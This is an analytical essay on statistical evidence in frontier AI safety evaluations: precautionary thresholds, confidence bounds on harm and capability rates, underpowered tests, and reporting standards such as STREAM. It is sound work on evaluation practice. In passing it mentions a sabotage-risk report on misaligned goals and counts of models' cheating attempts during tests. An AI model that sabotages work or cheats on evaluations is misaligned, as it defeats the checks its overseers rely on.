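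Shortly before Anthropic rewrote its policy, it handled doubt about a threshold differently. Under the old policy, a model that crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research needed a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold but did not want to rely only on that judgement, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. It had promised to do this for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This resembles a precautionary rule applied to one safeguard that takes little effort.

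### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

OpenAI has also applied its High level as a precaution, to ChatGPT agent for biological risks in July 2025 and to GPT-5.3-Codex for cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI's uncertainty about whether GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capabilities lasted only from August to September 2026, when the company concluded that the model had them.

The two companies' experiences show why an inconclusive result is hard to interpret when it arrives. Astra's was an early sign that the model had crossed the threshold, while the results of Anthropic's biological tests were still ambiguous in February 2026, nine months after the release of Claude Opus 4. A developer that waited for proof would have left Astra under weaker safeguards for weeks and might never have strengthened them for Opus 4.

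Google DeepMind's early-warning levels and the safety margins in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also let a developer act before a model reaches a threshold, by adding a lower trigger or a buffer. They don't by themselves settle who has to prove what. If a warning level is 5% and a model succeeds once in 60 trials, the upper bound on its success rate is 7.7%. That is below a 10% threshold but above the warning level, so the developer still needs a default for inconclusive results at that level.

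### Objections to the precautionary rule

False alarms can be burdensome. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to require roughly 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. Stricter filters also inconvenience legitimate users, such as biologists. However, Anthropic later judged that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost.

If a test is easy to repeat, the developer can also avoid most false alarms by running more trials, as in the 89-trial test described earlier. This does not work for slow studies with human participants. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to resolve its doubts about biology, but found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A false alarm could then last as long as the model is on the market.

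Acting as if a model had crossed a threshold when a test is inconclusive could be much more restrictive at later thresholds. Anthropic cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible". If a threshold requires safeguards that nobody can build, a developer following this approach could not release a model after an inconclusive test.

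Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped on its own, the world could become less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace of AI development. In Kaur's terms, this is an argument for a lower L. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, one company's delay prevents less harm. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will delay. Anthropic would prefer that outside bodies govern all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate.

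Critics can also object that any model can be called unproven, which is a serious problem if the policy does not specify what would count as proof. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using tests specified in advance and began to require a general case that a model was far enough below the threshold. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between current models and the threshold, because the science was not mature enough to predict the right size. Anthropic had practical reasons for the change, since fixed tests can miss new risks or be too strict. But the policy no longer had a number that a developer could meet and an outsider could check.

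Developers could still satisfy the rule, as Anthropic showed by clearing Claude Sonnet 4 when it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4. Policy writers can answer the objection more fully by specifying the test, the threshold and the required bound in advance, as the FDA did with its cut-offs. Some thresholds are so low that no affordable test could clear any model. For those, a precautionary rule amounts to permanent safeguards, and the policy should say so instead of requiring a test that cannot succeed.

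A third worry is that safeguards come to depend on judgement instead of data. In the cost table, the number of failures needed for release ranged from 2 to 107 depending on L and the prior odds, neither of which comes from the test. The developer may also control which safeguards are required once a threshold is reached. In May 2025, the month it first used the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered attacks by employees with lasting access to the systems that handle its models. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that its main concern was large numbers of users getting around the safeguards.

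The opposite default, leaving a model unrestricted after an inconclusive test, requires just as much judgement because it assumes that L × O₀ is low. Who makes the judgement matters more. A developer bears most of the losses from a delay but only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so its own L is likely to be too low. If its L is 10 and the public's is 1,000, then starting from even odds, the developer would be satisfied after 28 straight failures, while the public would want 82. If someone other than the developer set L and the prior odds before the test, the developer would at least be unable to adjust them to fit the result.

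## What published evaluation reports allow a reader to conclude

Someone outside the company can check a clearance only if the published report has enough numbers to recalculate the bound. For a pass-or-fail test, the report needs to give at least the number of successes and the number of trials. Reports often leave out one or both.

Kaur's preliminary review covered nine public documents, dated from 2023 to May 2025, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result in the nine documents included the exact numerator and denominator of a harm rate. The Claude 2 figure discussed earlier, four flagged prompts out of 328, fits that description. None of the documents described the dependence between trials, so readers could not tell how many independent trials a test was equivalent to.

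A harm rate is how often a model gives a harmful answer, while a capability rate is how often it succeeds at a dangerous task. The Clopper-Pearson method can bound either rate, but a bound on one is not a bound on the other. A model that refuses every harmful request has a harm rate near zero, but it might still be highly capable once someone removes the refusals.

Kaur's 95% upper bound for a test with no failures falls from 0.57% with AdvBench's 520 prompts to 0.14%, or about one in 701, with 2,100 prompts. The 2,100 prompts are a Chinese-language subset of SafetyBench, which consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. A perfect score would therefore limit how often the model picks a wrong answer, but not how often it causes harm or whether it has a dangerous capability.

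In their abstract, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi don't name the widely cited evaluations they found underpowered, so a reader can't tell which claims to doubt.

### Working out a missing sample size

A table in OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant lists safety scores on deliberately challenging prompts to three decimal places, but it doesn't give the number of prompts. Readers can estimate that number for the extremism category from its scores.

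GPT-5.3 Instant scored 1.000 in that category and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.943. OpenAI marked statistically significant changes between the two models with an asterisk, and did not mark this one. It tested for significance with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the prompts that one model passed and the other failed.

Suppose that every model answered the same prompts once and each answer either passed or failed. GPT-5.3 passed them all, so the two models differed only on the prompts that GPT-5.5 failed. Six failures would have been significant at the usual 5% level, since 2 × 0.5^6 is about 3%, so GPT-5.5 had at most five. Only a set of 53 prompts fits this limit and also produces the scores of 0.943 for GPT-5.5 and 0.981 for GPT-5.2 Instant.

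| Model | Score | Implied failures in 53 | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 1.000 | 0 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.981 | 1 | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.000 | 0 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.943 | 3 | 14.0% |

This reconstruction would be wrong if OpenAI sampled several answers per prompt or gave partial credit. If it is right, a score of 1.000 is compatible with a model that fails about one such prompt in 18. The missing asterisk is also weak reassurance, because a 53-prompt test would find a significant change only about 44% of the time if GPT-5.5 truly failed 10% of such prompts and GPT-5.3 passed them all.

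In an August update on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI wrote that the model "performs comparably" to its predecessor in most categories, which it defined as having no statistically significant difference. The strength of this evidence depends on the sample size. Kaur calculates that a test with 520 prompts has only a 22.6% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and that raising the chance to 80% takes about 3,700 prompts for each model. Reporting the largest difference compatible with the data would be more useful than saying the models perform comparably.

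These are all harm rates, and OpenAI's table sets no threshold for them. The same arithmetic would apply to a capability test with 53 tasks.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (August 2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Most of the standard's 28 criteria have a minimum requirement and a further requirement for full credit. Four of the criteria relate directly to an upper bound on capability.

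| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Number of questions or tasks used | If the test was shortened, its original size and how the evaluators chose the subset |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval with its confidence level, or another measure such as a standard error | Number of runs |
| Elicitation | Prompting, sampling, tools and scaffolding | Fine-tuning data, prompt design, sampling settings and limits on time or tokens |
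| Ruling a capability in or out | Whether a score could be strong evidence either way | Which scores would be, why, and whether the evaluators decided this before the test |

The standard lets the evaluator choose the uncertainty measure, which can hide the problem of repeated attempts. One of its sample answers reports an average score of 47.3% over ten full runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Another gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points for the same score. Variation of that size between ten runs would by itself produce an interval almost exactly as wide as the reported one.

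The interval therefore seems to leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the test had 48 questions, as in a third model answer, and each was marked either right or wrong, that uncertainty alone would be about 14 points in either direction. A developer who followed the example exactly could still publish an interval much too narrow for a claim about the wider capability.

McCaslin and colleagues state that the standard covers the quality of reporting, so a report can meet it while describing a badly flawed test. This limit is reasonable because readers can criticise a flawed test only if they know how it worked.

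In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used the standard to score the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports, which all came out before the standard, partly for their unusual detail.

Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. No report included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The best-documented test in each of the o3 and Claude reports at least partly met 11 criteria, compared with five for Gemini. But only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory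 troubleshooting questions that all three used in some form.

The scoring involved judgement. Two analysts usually scored independently, and all three authors then settled disagreements. They also invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalising the scores. The results cover only three reports, so they provide little evidence about the industry in 2026.

Reed and colleagues also show why a reader needs to know a test's format. On a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's designers later ran the version they recommend, in which a model must select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A developer relying on the easier version could have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1.

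### Conclusions without thresholds

A reader who can calculate the bound still needs a threshold to compare it with. Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety or what results would change their minds.

Many of the scores discussed here are high. OpenAI said its models could not yet meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, but were on the cusp of doing so. On three of its four biology tests, o3 matched or beat human experts, and on the fourth it was approaching the maximum score. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area, and published its results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly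 matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

An upper bound could not have justified these clearances, because even the observed scores were at or around expert level. The clearances depended on the argument that a model can do well on such tests and still not help much with a real weapon. That argument may be sound, since answering questions is easier than laboratory work, but the reports mostly did not state it.

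In cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's deep research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI judged this insufficient without specifying what score would have been enough. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. If the four challenges were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% upper bounds on the share each model could solve would be about 90% for Opus 4 and 53% for Sonnet 3.7. Under that assumption, four challenges are too few to rule out that Opus 4 could solve most similar challenges or that Sonnet 3.7 could solve half of them.

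Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. Anthropic measured 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but METR had already obtained 0.51 from the previous version of Sonnet on the same tasks. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. These examples show that weak elicitation can lower scores enough to make statistical uncertainty unimportant, but not how common weak elicitation is, because Stein-Perlman chose them for being bad.

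Anthropic also changed how it treated one test without explaining why. For Sonnet 3.7, it said that its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, was no longer a valid way to rule out the capability. In its report on the Claude 4 models, it did not repeat this and described the models as below the threshold on that test.

A commenter on the post defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning and so overstate how useful a model is in practice. A developer could use this argument to clear a model despite a high score, but it would be more convincing if the developer made it before seeing the score. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of fixing binding cut-offs, but they still want each company to publish, in advance, an indicative set of results that would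 raise its estimate of the risk. OpenAI already sets such indicative thresholds internally.

### When the tasks are too dangerous to publish

Companies have good reason to withhold some of this material, because a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. Under the STREAM standard, a developer can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body provides a statement about them for the report.

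In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues made a stricter proposal in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to limit what a paper may claim based on who can examine the evidence.

| Level of disclosure | When it applies | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | An ordinary scientific claim, since others can rerun the test |
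| Controlled | Publication is risky, but outside experts can review the material confidentially | A strong but qualified claim |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | Background only, and not a claim that a model is below a threshold |

Authors would list every safety claim in the paper, with the model version tested, the test conditions, the main uncertainties and the level of disclosure. They would also have to report a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty for every numerical safety claim. For the most hazardous material, a panel of five to seven academics and staff of government institutes would examine the prompts and scoring, then publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate.

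Vishwarupe and colleagues expect the objection that laboratories will publish elsewhere, and reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review. This may be true of research papers, but companies normally announce clearances in their own system cards, which the conference doesn't review. The proposed trial of the panel would also cover at most five papers a year. The proposal would probably affect clearances mainly indirectly, if regulators or companies adopted the same rule that evidence nobody else can examine cannot support a claim of safety.

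The proposal's sample submission claims that an imaginary model is below a threshold on the basis of 2,400 weapons-related prompts, but the public claim doesn't include the number of harmful answers, which a reader would need to calculate an upper bound on their rate. With no harmful answers, the 95% upper bound would be 0.12%, and with 24 it would be about 1.4%. The confidential panel would see the score for each prompt, but there is little reason to hide the total from everyone else, because a count of failures rarely helps an attacker, even when the prompts would.

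### What a reader needs to recompute a bound

Kaur proposes a reporting template with more than 20 entries and thinks that laboratories already hold the data for it. That is true of the counts, but not always of the detection rate, which takes extra runs on a positive control. The bound itself needs only these figures:

- the number of trials, and whether a trial is a task, a single attempt or a whole attack campaign;
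- the exact number of successes, counted in the same unit;
- the number of attempts at each task and the results for each task, or an estimate of the correlation between attempts;
- the number of refusals, crashes and cheating attempts, and how the evaluators counted them;
- the number of times the evaluators ran the test, the rule for stopping, and whether the final run used held-out seeds;
- the confidence level, whether the bound is one-sided, and the threshold the developer compared it with.
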